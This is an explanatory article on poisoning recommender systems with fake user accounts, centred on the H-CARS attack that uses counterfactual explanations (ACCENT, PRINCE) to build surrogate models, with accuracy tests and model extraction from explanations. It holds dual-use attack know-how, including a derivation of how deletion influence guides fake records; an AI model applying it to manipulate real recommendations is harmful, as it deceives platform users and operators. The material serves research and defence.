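# Poisoning recommender systems through counterfactual explanations

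## Recommender systems, fake users and counterfactual explanations

A recommender system is software that picks the few items in a large catalogue that a particular user is most likely to want, such as films on a streaming service, products in an online shop or stories on a news site. Most such systems work from records of what people have clicked, bought, watched or rated, and many let anyone open an account and add to those records. An attacker can therefore register fake accounts and carefully choose their activity to push an item into the recommendations of real users. Researchers have studied this problem for more than twenty years.

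Some recommenders can also give explanations for their recommendations. A counterfactual explanation lists the past actions without which the user would not have received a given recommendation. In *The Dark Side of Explanations*, Chen, Silvestri and colleagues (2023) describe an attacker who collects these explanations and uses them to design fake accounts. They named the attack H-CARS (Horn-Clause Attacks to Recommender Systems), and to their knowledge it was the first of its type.

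### From a table of clicks to a list of recommendations

A recommender works from a user-item matrix, a table with a row for every user and a column for every item. In the simplest version, a cell holds 1 if the user has interacted with the item and 0 if not. The items marked 1 in a user's row are that user's interaction history. A 0 usually means that the user has never come across the item, not that they dislike it. Most cells are 0. MovieLens-100K, a set of film ratings used in much of the research in this field, holds 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films by 943 users, which leaves about 94 per cent of the table empty. In *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Huang, Mu and colleagues (2021) describe the recommender's task as inferring a complete table of predicted scores from the sparse one.

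Collaborative filtering does this using patterns across many users, on the assumption that people who agreed in the past will probably agree again. Early systems looked for a user's nearest neighbours in the table. Later ones mostly learn embeddings, which are short lists of numbers, one list for each user and one for each item. In matrix factorisation, the most widely used method of this family before neural networks, the predicted score is the inner product of the two lists. For example, a user with the embedding (0.9, 0.1) and a film with (0.8, 0.2) give 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, while a film with (0.1, 0.9) gives the same user only 0.18. Training starts from arbitrary embeddings and adjusts them repeatedly until the predicted scores come close to the entries already in the table. Neural collaborative filtering keeps the embeddings but passes them through a neural network, which can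 capture relations that an inner product misses.

Once the model has scored every pair of user and item, the system leaves out the items a user has already seen, ranks the rest by score and shows the user the k highest, called the top-k list.

Some newer recommenders use a language model, either to produce the recommendations or to give a conventional recommender richer descriptions of users and items. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies of these systems and still treats registering fake accounts as a standard way to corrupt the training data.

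### How a fake user changes other people's recommendations

Data poisoning means changing a model's behaviour by adding or altering its training data. A recommender is unusually exposed to it because it trains on what users do. An attacker can open accounts, click or rate items like any other customer, and wait for the operator to retrain the model, all without breaking into a server. These accounts are called fake users, and the item whose ranking the attacker wants to raise or lower is called the target item.

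*Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems* (Mobasher, Burke and colleagues, 2005) gives a small example with a nearest-neighbour system for books. Alice has rated several books from 1 to 5. Of the seven other genuine users, the one whose ratings are most like hers disliked a certain book, so the system predicts that Alice would give it a 2. Eve, whose book it is, adds three fake profiles that rate it highly. One of them happens to match Alice's ratings more closely than any genuine user's profile does, so the prediction rises to 5 and the system recommends the book to Alice.

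Fake users have a less direct but similar effect when the recommender uses embeddings. All users share one embedding for each item, and training fits it to everyone who has interacted with the item, including fake users. Suppose the target is the film with embedding (0.1, 0.9). The attacker creates accounts whose histories resemble those of users near (0.9, 0.1), and has each account watch the target as well. Training can reduce its error on these accounts by moving the film's embedding towards theirs, say to (0.6, 0.5). The predicted score for the real user at (0.9, 0.1) then rises from 0.18 to 0.59, although her history has not changed. She sees the film only if its score exceeds that of the last item on her recommendation list.

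An attacker may also want to remove a rival's item from people's lists. Researchers first called the two kinds of attack "push" and "nuke", but now usually call them promotion and demotion. Huang and colleagues study only promotion, reasoning that one can demote an item by promoting others above it. The work on counterfactual explanations also focuses on promotion. Other attacks have no target item and are meant to worsen recommendations in general.

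### From hand-made profiles to optimised ones

The first studies built fake profiles from simple rules. Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, added between 25 and 100 fake users to 7,463 real users of a film site. In the stronger of their two methods, each fake user rated every film close to its average and gave the target films the highest mark. A hundred of these accounts raised the number of target films in people's top-40 lists by 1,918 per cent on a recommender that compares users with users, and by 117 per cent on one that compares items with items. Accounts that rate all 3,404 films in a catalogue are conspicuous, but the average prediction error, which an operator would normally watch, rose by no more than 0.023 on a five-point scale in any of the experiments.

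The bandwagon attack requires less knowledge than rating every item near its average, because the attacker doesn't need to know the averages. Each fake user rates the target item, a few best-sellers and some other items chosen at random. Many real users have the best-sellers in their histories, so the fake profiles are likely to resemble a large number of them, and an attacker can find out what sells without inside knowledge. Mobasher and colleagues used *The Da Vinci Code* as their example of a best-seller. They found the attack much weaker against item-to-item recommenders. It has since become the standard baseline for more elaborate attacks.

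Recipes of this sort do not use information about how the recommender works. Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, instead calculated which fake ratings to use. When training has finished, no small change to any embedding improves the fit. This condition yields equations for how the embeddings would shift if a fake rating changed slightly, and their method uses these to adjust the fake ratings step by step in whichever direction helps the attacker most. Fang and colleagues (2020), in *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*, extended the approach to matrix-factorisation systems that output ranked lists, and estimated which real users matter most for a given target so that the computation could concentrate on them. Huang and colleagues then extended the approach to neural recommenders.

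The usual measure of success is the hit ratio, the share of real users who have the target item in their top-k list, written HR@10 for lists of ten. Huang and colleagues tested attacks on MovieLens-100K with fake users equal to 5 per cent of the real ones (about 47 accounts). For films that almost nobody had rated, HR@10 was zero without an attack, 0.0024 with the bandwagon attack and 0.0206 with the optimised attack. The last two figures correspond to about two and nineteen of the 943 real users. Each user's list has room for ten of the 1,682 films, so the average film has an HR@10 of about 0.006, and the optimised attack raised these little-known films to more than three times that level. Its advantage was smaller for target films drawn at random, whose HR@10 rose from 0.0025 to 0.0081 with the bandwagon attack and to 0.0151 with the optimised one.

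The literature has grown a good deal since then. *Poisoning Attacks against Recommender Systems* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reviews 45 papers and places H-CARS among the attacks that exploit a particular type of recommender, in this case explainable ones.

### The attacker's problem, and why he needs a copy of the model

All the optimised attacks start from the same problem. The attacker chooses the fake interactions, but what he cares about is the hit ratio after the operator has retrained the model on real and fake data together. One optimisation therefore sits inside another. In the form that Chen and colleagues use, with the attacker's choice written out explicitly:

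$$\max_{Y'} \; HR(t;\,\theta^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \left[ L(Y, \hat{Y}_\theta) + L(Y', \hat{Y}'_\theta) \right]$$

Here Y is the matrix of real interactions, Y′ the matrix of fake ones and t the target item. The symbol θ stands for everything the model learns, including the embeddings, and L is the training loss, which measures how far the model's predictions (marked with hats) are from the recorded interactions. The right-hand side describes ordinary training, in which the operator finds the parameters θ* that best fit all the data, unaware that some of it is fake. On the left-hand side, the attacker chooses the Y′ that makes this training produce the highest hit ratio for t. The attacker also faces limits that the formula omits. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) groups them as knowledge, cost and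 the need to stay unnoticed. In practice, they cap the number of fake users and the number of items each can interact with.

The problem is hard even for someone who knows everything about the system. The system must be retrained to see the effect of each change to Y′, and Huang and colleagues estimate that a direct solution could take thousands of rounds of training for each fake user. The hit ratio is also hard to optimize because it counts only the people whose list includes the target. It doesn't change as the target climbs from 500th place to 11th, then jumps when the target enters the list. Attackers therefore replace it with a smooth quantity that improves as the target's score approaches that of the last item shown.

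Attacks also depend on how much the attacker knows. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three levels. A white-box attacker has the model's design, parameters and training data, as Li and colleagues assumed to study the worst case. A grey-box attacker has some of this, such as ratings that a shop displays in public. A black-box attacker has neither the parameters nor the code and can only query the system and see the results. The black-box case is the realistic one for most outsiders, who cannot use the formula above directly because they cannot carry out the training step on its right-hand side.

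The common remedy is a surrogate model, which the attacker trains to imitate the recommender. He solves the two-level problem on the surrogate, then registers the resulting fake users with the real service, relying on them to have the same effect there. Some black-box attackers instead learn by trial and error on the live system. There is some evidence that fake users still work when the surrogate differs from the real model. When Huang and colleagues designed theirs on a network with the wrong number of layers, the hit ratio for random targets on MovieLens-100K was 0.0150, practically the same as with the right network. In another test, on a larger film dataset, an attacker who saw only 30 per cent of the ratings reached 0.0092, against 0.0099 with all of them. But in both tests the attacker had a large set of genuine training data and knew what family of model he was copying. An outsider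 with less than that has to learn about the model from its recommendations, and a bare top-k list gives him little information because it shows which items ranked highest for a user but not which parts of the user's history put them there.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation supplies that link. Suppose a man has watched forty films on a streaming service, and the service now recommends a documentary about deep-sea diving. The explanation might read, "If you had not watched these two submarine films, this documentary would not be in your list." A counterfactual explanation of a recommendation is a smallest set of the user's past interactions whose removal would push the recommended item out of the top-k list. The definition requires a smallest set because deleting all forty films would probably remove the documentary too, but the man would learn nothing from that.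 The familiar label "because you watched" is a weaker statement, since it mentions a related film without any claim about what would have happened otherwise.

Counterfactual explanations come from machine learning more broadly, where the typical user has received an unfavourable automated decision. *The Effect of Data Poisoning on Counterfactual Explanations* (Artelt, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) describes their appeal there as recourse, because they suggest changes that would lead to a more favourable result. A rejected loan applicant, for example, might learn what income would have been enough. In a recommender, the change is a deletion from the user's history.

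Designers have good reasons to want counterfactual explanations. Neural recommenders are opaque, which Chen and colleagues note may limit their use in critical domains. The man with the documentary can recognise two films in his viewing history, whereas a list of embedding values would not help him. If his daughter watched them on his account, he can see where the recommendation came from and, if the service lets him edit his history, which entries to delete. These benefits depend on the explanation being correct. Retraining the recommender to test every possible deletion would be far too slow, so practical methods such as ACCENT, which Chen and colleagues used, rely on estimates.

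An attacker can use the same two films to learn how the model connects one item with another. In H-CARS, he collects many such explanations, along with whatever real interactions he can observe, and trains a surrogate model on them. He uses the surrogate to work out which fake users, with which histories, would most promote his target item, then registers them with the real service. The operator later retrains the recommender on data that include the fake users. If the surrogate was a good enough copy, the target item rises in real users' recommendation lists.

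## How a counterfactual explanation is computed, and how often it is correct

An attacker who trains a surrogate on counterfactual explanations needs most of them to be true. Retraining the recommender to test every deletion is impractical, because a user with forty films in her history has 780 pairs and 9,880 triples that might be the explanation. The accuracy of an explanation therefore depends on the shortcut used to find it.

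### PRINCE, an exact method for networks

*PRINCE* (Ghazimatin, Balalau and colleagues, 2019) solves the problem exactly for recommenders that work on a network whose nodes are users, items, reviews and categories. Each purchase, rating or review adds a link. The recommender scores items by Personalized PageRank, which follows an imaginary walker who starts at the user's node and moves along links at random. At every step, the walker has a fixed chance of jumping back to the user's node. An item's score is the share of time the walker spends at its node, and the system recommends the highest-scoring item that is new to the user.

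Deleting one of the user's past actions removes a link that leaves her node. Ghazimatin and colleagues proved that an item's score after such deletions is the product of two factors. The first reflects how often the walker returns to the user and is the same for every item, so it doesn't affect which of two items ranks higher. The second is a sum with one term for each remaining action. PRINCE can therefore rank the actions by how much each favours the recommended item over a possible replacement, and delete them in that order until the replacement ranks higher. It does this for every possible replacement and keeps the smallest set of deleted actions.

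In the paper's small example, a user has two past actions. The recommended item scores 0.160 and its rival scores 0.085. The first action favours the recommended item by 0.095, while the second favours the rival by 0.022. Without the first action, the scores become 0.078 and 0.110, which puts the rival ahead, so that action alone is the explanation.

A PRINCE explanation concerns first place only, which amounts to a top-k list with k equal to 1. The same is true of ACCENT.

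### ACCENT and the effect of removing one record

A neural recommender's scores do not split into separate terms like this. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Recommenders*, Tran, Ghazimatin and Saha Roy (2021) introduced ACCENT, the method used in H-CARS. It still closes the score gap between two items one action at a time, but it estimates each action's contribution instead of calculating it exactly.

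The estimates come from influence functions, a tool that statisticians developed in the 1970s to work out how much a fitted model depends on any one data point. (Fang and colleagues used the same tool to design fake users.) Suppose the operator trains the recommender on n records, each of them one user's interaction with one item. Training looks for the parameters that make the average loss as small as possible:

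$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i, \theta)$$

Every record has a weight of 1/n in this average. If the weight of one record z goes up by a small amount ε, the best parameters shift slightly, at the rate

$$\left.\frac{d\hat{\theta}_{\epsilon,z}}{d\epsilon}\right|_{\epsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z, \hat{\theta})$$

The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which the loss on z rises fastest, and how steeply. H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, and describes how sharply that loss rises as the parameters move away from their best values. Multiplying by its inverse turns the pull of one record into a movement of the parameters, which is large where the loss is nearly flat and small where it curves steeply. Removing z altogether changes its weight by −1/n, so the new parameters are approximately given by

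$$\hat{\theta}^{-z} - \hat{\theta} \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z, \hat{\theta})$$

Everything on the right-hand side comes from the model that the operator has already trained, so there is no need to train another.

A model with a single parameter shows how good the approximation can be. Ten people rate a film, their average is 4.0, and one of them gave it a 1. The model's parameter is the average, the number that minimises the squared error. The formula estimates that removing the 1 would raise the average by (4 − 1)/10, to 4.3. The true figure is 39/9, or about 4.33. The small error arises because the formula extrapolates in a straight line from a tiny change in the rating's weight to its complete removal.

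Neural recommenders have so many parameters that working with the whole of H would take a great deal of computation. ACCENT therefore uses an existing shortcut, Fast Influence Analysis (FIA), which assumes that removing a record changes only the embeddings of the user and the item concerned. The loss also has a more complicated shape than a bowl, and H may have no inverse, so Tran and colleagues add a small constant to its diagonal to make sure that it has one.

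### From influence scores to an explanation

With the estimated parameters, ACCENT recalculates the score that the recommender would give an item i for user u. The influence score of a record is the resulting drop:

$$I(z, \hat{y}_{u,i}) = \hat{y}_{u,i} - \hat{y}_{u,i}^{-z}$$

A recommended item X stays recommended as long as its score is higher than the other items' scores, even if its own score falls. ACCENT therefore uses each record's influence on the gap between the scores of X and a replacement Y, which is the record's influence on X minus its influence on Y. If removing a film would lower both scores equally, that film has no influence on the gap.

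Later work on another method confirms that the gap between an item's score and its rivals' scores matters. In *Plausible Counterfactual Explanations of Recommendations*, Černý, Němeček and colleagues (2025) generated some explanations that aimed only to bring an item's score below a threshold. About 30 per cent of these left the item in the top-k list, which can happen when the same deletions also lower its rivals' scores.

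For a set of records Z, ACCENT adds up the separate influences. It predicts that Y will overtake X when the total exceeds the present gap:

$$\sum_{z \in Z} \left[ I(z, \hat{y}_{u,X}) - I(z, \hat{y}_{u,Y}) \right] \;>\; \hat{y}_{u,X} - \hat{y}_{u,Y}$$

Adding up the effects of removing each item is a second approximation. Removing one of two submarine films might have little effect while the other is still in the history, but removing both might have a large one. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate gets worse as more items are removed, but they expect most explanations to be short.

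If the influences do add up, the search is easy. For each candidate replacement, normally another item in the original top-k list, ACCENT sorts the user's history by influence on the gap and takes items from the top until their total influence exceeds the gap. No smaller set could do so, because the items with the most influence come first. If ACCENT reaches an item with zero or negative influence before then, the candidate cannot overtake X, and ACCENT moves on to the next. It returns the smallest set it finds, together with the replacement. For one MovieLens user, it explained that without *Contact* and *Fargo* the system would have recommended *Donnie Brasco* instead of *The Silence of the Lambs*.

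Suppose a user's history consists of items A, B, C and D. The recommender gives X a score of 0.80 and Y a score of 0.62, a gap of 0.18. The estimated influences on the gap are 0.12 for A, 0.09 for B, 0.02 for C and −0.03 for D. (Removing D would widen the gap.) ACCENT first removes A, which reduces the estimated gap to 0.06, and then B, which reduces it to −0.03. Y now scores higher than X, so the search stops at {A, B}. If no other replacement for X needs fewer than two items, the explanation is that without A and B the user would have received Y. The explanation omits C, although C also helped X a little.

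The margin in this example is only 0.03. If removing A and B together really reduces the gap by 0.17 instead of 0.21, X stays in first place and the explanation is false.

### How often the explanations survive retraining

Tran and colleagues tested ACCENT by retraining the recommender, the step ACCENT is meant to avoid. They generated an explanation for the top recommendation of each of the 452 MovieLens-100K users who had at least ten positive and ten negative ratings. They then deleted the films in the explanation from the training data, retrained the recommender and checked whether the predicted replacement had taken first place. They did this for two models, neural collaborative filtering (NCF) and relational collaborative filtering (RCF), a later design that also uses data on how items relate to one another.

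With replacements from the top five, 57.3 per cent of the explanations were correct for NCF, and they contained 4.73 films on average. For RCF, 81.9 per cent were correct, with an average of 2.83 films. Drawing the replacement from the top ten or twenty changed the success rates by less than one percentage point. For NCF, 193 of the 452 explanations failed the test. Some of these may have been only partly wrong, because an explanation also fails if X loses first place to an item other than Y. The published percentages do not separate these cases from those in which X stayed first.

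ACCENT's main advantage over simpler uses of influence scores was that its explanations were shorter. Deleting films in order of their influence on X alone, without considering a replacement, worked for 54.2 per cent of users on NCF but took 9.08 films. RCF also has attention weights, numbers inside the network that set how much each past item counts towards a prediction. Choosing films by these weights worked 73.0 per cent of the time and took 9.36 films.

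Tran and colleagues trace the failures to both approximations. FIA's assumption that only a few embeddings change is too simple for NCF. FIA's estimates of influence for NCF correlated fairly well with the real drops in score (0.77), but the amounts were often far off. For sets of films, the typical error was 0.36, about the same as if it had guessed the average influence every time, since the true influences had a standard deviation of 0.34. The estimates for RCF were much better, with a typical error of 1.17 against a standard deviation of about 3.7. Adding up influences also sometimes overestimates the effect of a set, so the search stops too early, as it would in the example if A and B were worth only 0.17.

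Both problems have remedies. ACCENT could recalculate more of the parameters, or the operator could retrain the model after each search and resume the search if the recommendation had not changed. But recalculating more parameters could take much more computation, and retraining would again require at least one round of training per explanation.

In *On the Relationship Between Counterfactual Explainer and Recommender*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) independently tested ACCENT on NCF for 100 sampled users. On almost the same MovieLens data as Tran and colleagues used, 53 to 54 per cent of its explanations held, a similar result to theirs. On Yelp restaurant ratings, only 27 to 29 per cent did. The successful explanations contained about ten films or twelve restaurants, more than in those of Tran and colleagues.

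When Liu and colleagues varied the size of NCF's embeddings from 8 to 32 numbers, the explanations became less reliable as the recommender fitted its data more closely. They suggest that a poorly fitted model has little confidence in its first choice, so almost any deletion changes it, while changing a well-fitted model's first choice requires more accurate estimates of influence. Because they measured fit on the training data, it is less clear that explanations get worse as recommendations improve for real users.

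They also found very short explanations risky. As an alternative to influence functions, they took a trained model of another type, trained it further without the record in question and recorded how the scores changed. The resulting explanations averaged little more than one item, and at most 10 per cent were correct. They think this is because the model had already learned from the record and further training did not undo this.

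### Removal by retraining and removal from the input

All these tests remove a film by training a new model without the record that the user watched it. Some recommenders allow another kind of removal that takes much less computation. They take a user's history as input, as a row of ones and zeros, so one can change a film's 1 to a 0 and run the same model again with its parameters fixed. The film is no longer in the user's history, but the model keeps whatever it learned from the record during training. NCF does not allow this test because its only inputs are the ID numbers of a user and an item.

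In *From Top-1 to Top-K*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) compared eleven explanation methods under one protocol. An explanation succeeded if deleting the inputs it named removed the recommended item from the top-k list. They sampled 500 users from each dataset and sought an explanation for every item on each user's list. With matrix factorisation, MovieLens-1M (a larger collection of film ratings) and top-3 lists, ACCENT succeeded in 18 per cent of cases and PRINCE in 14 per cent.

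LXR (Learning to eXplain Recommendations) did best in that comparison, with 81 per cent. Barkan, Bogina and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *A Counterfactual Framework for Learning and Evaluating Explanations for Recommender Systems*. LXR learns in advance, from many users, to score how relevant each item in a user's history is to a particular recommendation. Its training favours scores that identify the data with the most effect on that recommendation. LXR works with any recommender through which one can calculate gradients. Once trained, it took 0.002 seconds to produce an explanation for one film in a top-5 list, while ACCENT took 0.3 seconds.

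LXR's lead on MovieLens-1M is partly due to the number of films it deleted. LXR only produces scores, so Nguyen and colleagues used every film that scored above 0.5 as the explanation, which gave sets of 11.2 films on average. ACCENT almost always deleted one film, from histories that average about 95. Its search stops as soon as the predicted gap closes, whereas a fixed threshold doesn't limit the size of the set.

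Set size cannot be the whole reason. On music ratings from Yahoo, LXR succeeded in 71 per cent of cases by deleting an average of only 2.5 items. ACCENT succeeded in 27 per cent with an average of 0.9, which means it sometimes deleted nothing. PRINCE deleted about ten films on MovieLens-1M and still had the lowest success rate of the three, perhaps because its calculations describe random walks on a network rather than matrix factorisation.

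The criterion also puts ACCENT at a disadvantage. Tran and colleagues designed its search only to move an item out of first place. If a film drops from first to second, ACCENT's prediction was correct, but the explanation counts as a failure because the film is still on a top-3 list.

A different set-up can give the opposite impression. *From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives* (Cahlik, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) also tested deletions on MovieLens-1M. Its recommender was a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a user's history and then reconstructs a score for every item. Films were deleted from each user's history to push the top recommendation out of the top five. ACCENT succeeded for 99 per cent of users, deleting 10.4 films on average, and LXR for 93 per cent, deleting 15.9. These averages exclude sets of one or two films, which made up 7 per cent of ACCENT's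 successes.

Cahlik and colleagues counted an explanation as a failure if it needed more than 50 films. This suggests that each method could keep deleting films until the recommended one dropped out, which would make a high success rate easy to achieve. Even a method that simply picked the past films most similar to the recommended one worked for 95 or 96 per cent of users, with about 16 deletions. The number of deletions is more informative, and by that measure ACCENT was the best of the seven methods they compared.

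The table sets out the tests of ACCENT side by side.

| Test | Removal | Recommender and data | What counts as success | Success rate | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and colleagues | Retraining | NCF, MovieLens-100K | Predicted replacement takes first place | 57% | 4.7 |
| Tran and colleagues | Retraining | RCF, MovieLens-100K | Predicted replacement takes first place | 82% | 2.8 |
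| Liu and colleagues | Retraining | NCF, MovieLens-100K | Predicted replacement takes first place | 53–54% | 9.8–9.9 |
| Liu and colleagues | Retraining | NCF, Yelp | Predicted replacement takes first place | 27–29% | 11.7–12.7 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Input deletion | Matrix factorisation, MovieLens-1M | Item leaves the top 3 | 18% | 1.0 |
| Cahlik and colleagues | Input deletion | Variational autoencoder, MovieLens-1M | Item leaves the top 5 | 99% | 10.4 |

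The 18 and 99 per cent figures measure different things from the 57 per cent figure, so they do not contradict it. The retraining tests are more relevant to poisoning, because fake users have an effect only when the operator retrains the model.

### Errors that do not average out

Some of the errors in explanations may follow a pattern, in which case an attacker could not rely on them to cancel out over a large number of explanations, as random errors would. Hasami and Mansoury (2025), in *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Counterfactual Explanations using Large Language Models*, argue that ACCENT is biased towards popular items. A best-seller appears in many training records, so training updates its embedding more often, and it tends to have a high influence score for many different predictions.

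Hasami and Mansoury's evidence for this is mixed. They ran ACCENT for 500 users of MovieLens-1M and 500 buyers of video games on Amazon, half of them with mostly popular items in their histories and half with mostly obscure ones. The explanations did not exactly match the popularity of the users' histories, but they came much closer than explanations made up of each user's most popular items. Hasami and Mansoury then had a language model describe each user's tastes, and used the description to filter out films that didn't seem to fit before running ACCENT. On MovieLens, this shifted the explanations of people with obscure tastes towards less popular films, as one would expect if ACCENT favoured popular ones. But it shifted the explanations of people with popular tastes towards more popular films and closer to their histories, which suggests that ACCENT had been choosing films that were too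 obscure for them. Most of the improvements were not statistically significant.

Some participants in a study by Černý and colleagues noticed a similar bias in a different kind of explanation. The 20 participants saw shop recommendations based on their own bank transactions, with explanations. Some said that large chains where they rarely shopped kept appearing in the explanations, and that they learned more from explanations involving smaller shops. The recommender ignored how often a person had visited each shop, so the bias may have come from the recommender rather than the explanation method.

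Černý and colleagues also define a plausible explanation as one that leaves a likely history after the deletions, judging by the histories in the training data. The smallest set of deletions may not be plausible. The researchers used a linear recommender, for which an optimisation program can find the smallest change exactly in most cases. On Yelp data, that change averaged 1.65 deletions. The average rose to 4.16 when the remaining history had to be at least as likely as the median one in the training data. Methods that look only for the smallest set, such as ACCENT, may therefore describe what the model would do for users unlike most of those it learned from. However, the participants did not clearly miss plausibility. They rated the version that ignored it and gave the shortest explanations above three of the four alternatives.

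An attacker also has to work with missing explanations. In Hasami and Mansoury's tests, ACCENT found no explanation for 14.6 per cent of cases on MovieLens-1M and 27.1 per cent on Amazon. They point out that a single recommendation can have several valid explanations, which may even seem to contradict one another, and that a user normally sees only one.

The explanations an attacker collects are therefore a noisy signal. If a service used NCF and the success rate on MovieLens-100K carried over to it, about 430 of every 1,000 explanations would turn out to be false when the model was retrained, and the attacker could not tell which ones from the explanations alone. A false explanation can still carry some information about how the model connects one item with another, because ACCENT calculates it from the recommender's own embeddings and gradients, and even for NCF its estimates correlated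 at 0.77 with the true effects.

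## What a counterfactual explanation reveals

A false explanation still reveals things that the user did. ACCENT's explanation may be wrong that a man would not have been recommended the diving documentary if he hadn't watched two submarine films, but ACCENT chose both films from his history, so anyone who reads the explanation learns that he watched them. The explanation also gives information about the model, because it shows a point at which the recommendation should change and which of his past actions influenced the recommendation most. An attacker who wants to promote an item has little use for one man's viewing habits, but he can use the information about the model to build a surrogate, and the influential actions to decide what his fake users should watch.

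### What an outsider can infer from one explanation

In the earlier example, a user had items A, B, C and D in her history, and ACCENT's explanation was that without A and B she would have been recommended Y instead of X. Suppose an outsider reads this and knows how ACCENT works but does not see the scores.

He learns that A and B are in her history and that X and Y are not, since the recommender leaves out items she has already seen. He learns nothing about C and D, not even that they exist. All of this holds whether or not the explanation is correct.

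He also learns something about where X and Y change places in the model:

$$\hat{y}_{u,X} > \hat{y}_{u,Y} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \hat{y}^{-\{A,B\}}_{u,X} < \hat{y}^{-\{A,B\}}_{u,Y}$$

The superscript marks the scores after deleting A and B. ACCENT looks for a smallest set, so deleting only one of them should leave X in first place. X should still rank first with the history {B, C, D} but not with {C, D}, which is one item shorter. An outsider who knew the rest of her history could tell, to within one item, where the recommendation changes. But these conclusions may be false, as many of ACCENT's predictions for NCF were.

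The inequalities about influence are more dependable. Write G for the present gap between X and Y, and Δ(z) for the estimated influence of item z on that gap. ACCENT deletes the most influential items first and stops as soon as their total exceeds the gap, so the outsider can infer that

$$\Delta(A) + \Delta(B) > G, \qquad \max\{\Delta(A), \Delta(B)\} \le G, \qquad \Delta(z) \le \min\{\Delta(A), \Delta(B)\} \;\text{ for every other } z$$

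The outsider does not know the values, but he can deduce that A and B both favour X over Y, that one of them accounts for more than half of the gap, and that no other item in her history has more influence than either. ACCENT also tried other replacements for X and found none that needed only one deletion, so he can deduce a similar inequality for each of them. These inequalities describe ACCENT's estimates, which come from the trained model, so they remain true even if retraining shows the explanation to be wrong.

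Wang, Qian and Miao (2022), in *DualCF*, make a similar observation about classifiers, models that sort inputs into classes such as "approve" and "reject". A counterfactual explanation of a rejected loan is a slightly altered application that the model would approve. Suppose the model's score must rise by 6, and each unit of income adds 3 while each unit of savings adds 1. The applicant needs two more units of income or six more of savings, so an explanation that minimises the total change will change income. From several such explanations, an attacker can work out at least part of the model's ranking of features by importance.

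### From removing a record to adding one

The formula behind ACCENT suggests that explanations about deletions can help a poisoner, even though he can add records but cannot delete anyone else's. The following argument, which Chen and colleagues do not make, requires only a change of sign.

ACCENT estimates the effect of removing a record z by reducing its weight in training by 1/n. Adding a second copy of the record increases its weight by 1/n instead, which gives

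$$\hat{\theta}^{+z} - \hat{\theta} \;\approx\; -\frac{1}{n}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z, \hat{\theta}) \;\approx\; -\left(\hat{\theta}^{-z} - \hat{\theta}\right)$$

The parameters move equally far in the opposite direction. For changes this small, the scores follow in proportion:

$$\hat{y}^{+z}_{u,i} - \hat{y}_{u,i} \;\approx\; \hat{y}_{u,i} - \hat{y}^{-z}_{u,i} = I(z, \hat{y}_{u,i})$$

A record's influence score therefore also estimates how much a second copy of it would raise the prediction. In the example, removing A narrows the gap between X and Y from 0.18 to 0.06, so a second copy of A should widen it to about 0.30.

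The symmetry is only approximate. In the earlier example of ten film ratings, the formula estimates that adding another 1 would lower the average by 0.30 and that removing the existing 1 would raise it by 0.30. The average would actually fall by 0.27 or rise by 0.33. The error grows when many records change together, as in an attack. Forty-seven fake users with a hundred items each would add 4,700 records to a dataset of 100,000.

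A more serious limit is that the attacker cannot add anything to this user's history. Chen and colleagues state that he cannot modify the interactions of legitimate users. He can put A in a fake user's history, but that record has a different gradient, which the explanation does not measure. Much of A's influence on the real user's recommendations comes through her embedding, which a fake user's record does not directly change. The attacker can affect her recommendations only through the parameters all users share, which are the item embeddings and, in a neural recommender, the network weights.

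The explanation still gives the attacker some guidance on how to use those shared parts. If A and B are the main reasons the model gives X a high score, people with both in their histories probably have embeddings that suit X. A fake user with A, B and the target item in its history should therefore help promote the target to those people. So the attacker learns which items to include with the target in a fake user's history, but not how large the effect will be.

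### Copying a classifier from its explanations

Researchers have mostly used classifiers to study how much an attacker can learn about a model from many explanations. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) describe their paper, *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, as the first such study. They trained small neural networks on three public datasets to predict whether Americans in a 1994 census sample earned more than $50,000, whether offenders in Florida would reoffend within two years (the COMPAS data), and whether Taiwanese credit card holders would default. The attacker submits a person's details and receives the prediction and a counterfactual explanation, which is a similar person for whom the prediction would be different. The attacker then trains a surrogate model on both, treating each explanation as another labelled example. Aïvodji and colleagues measured fidelity, the share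 of test cases in which the surrogate and the original make the same prediction.

With 1,000 queries, fidelity was 94 to 95 per cent on the income data, 92 to 94 per cent on COMPAS and 98 to 99 per cent on credit default. The attacker did not need to know the network's architecture, because trying several and keeping the best worked about as well. An attack that used only the predictions did much worse, even with every available query. On the income data, it reached 81 per cent with 8,059 queries.

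That comparison overstates the advantage of the explanations. On the income data, the surrogate trained on predictions alone predicted people's actual incomes correctly 76 per cent of the time, which is also the share of people in the dataset who earn $50,000 or less. On credit default, its accuracy was 78 per cent, again the share of the larger class. In both cases, the surrogate had apparently learned little more than to give everyone the more common answer. Explanations avoid this problem because each one supplies an example from the other class, but a balanced set of ordinary queries might also have removed much of the difference.

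Fidelity also depended on what the attacker knew about the people in the data. On the income data, it was still about 93 per cent when the attacker knew only how each attribute was distributed on its own. It fell to between 84 and 86 per cent when the attacker knew nothing and generated people uniformly at random, not far above the 81 per cent of the surrogate that had learned almost nothing.

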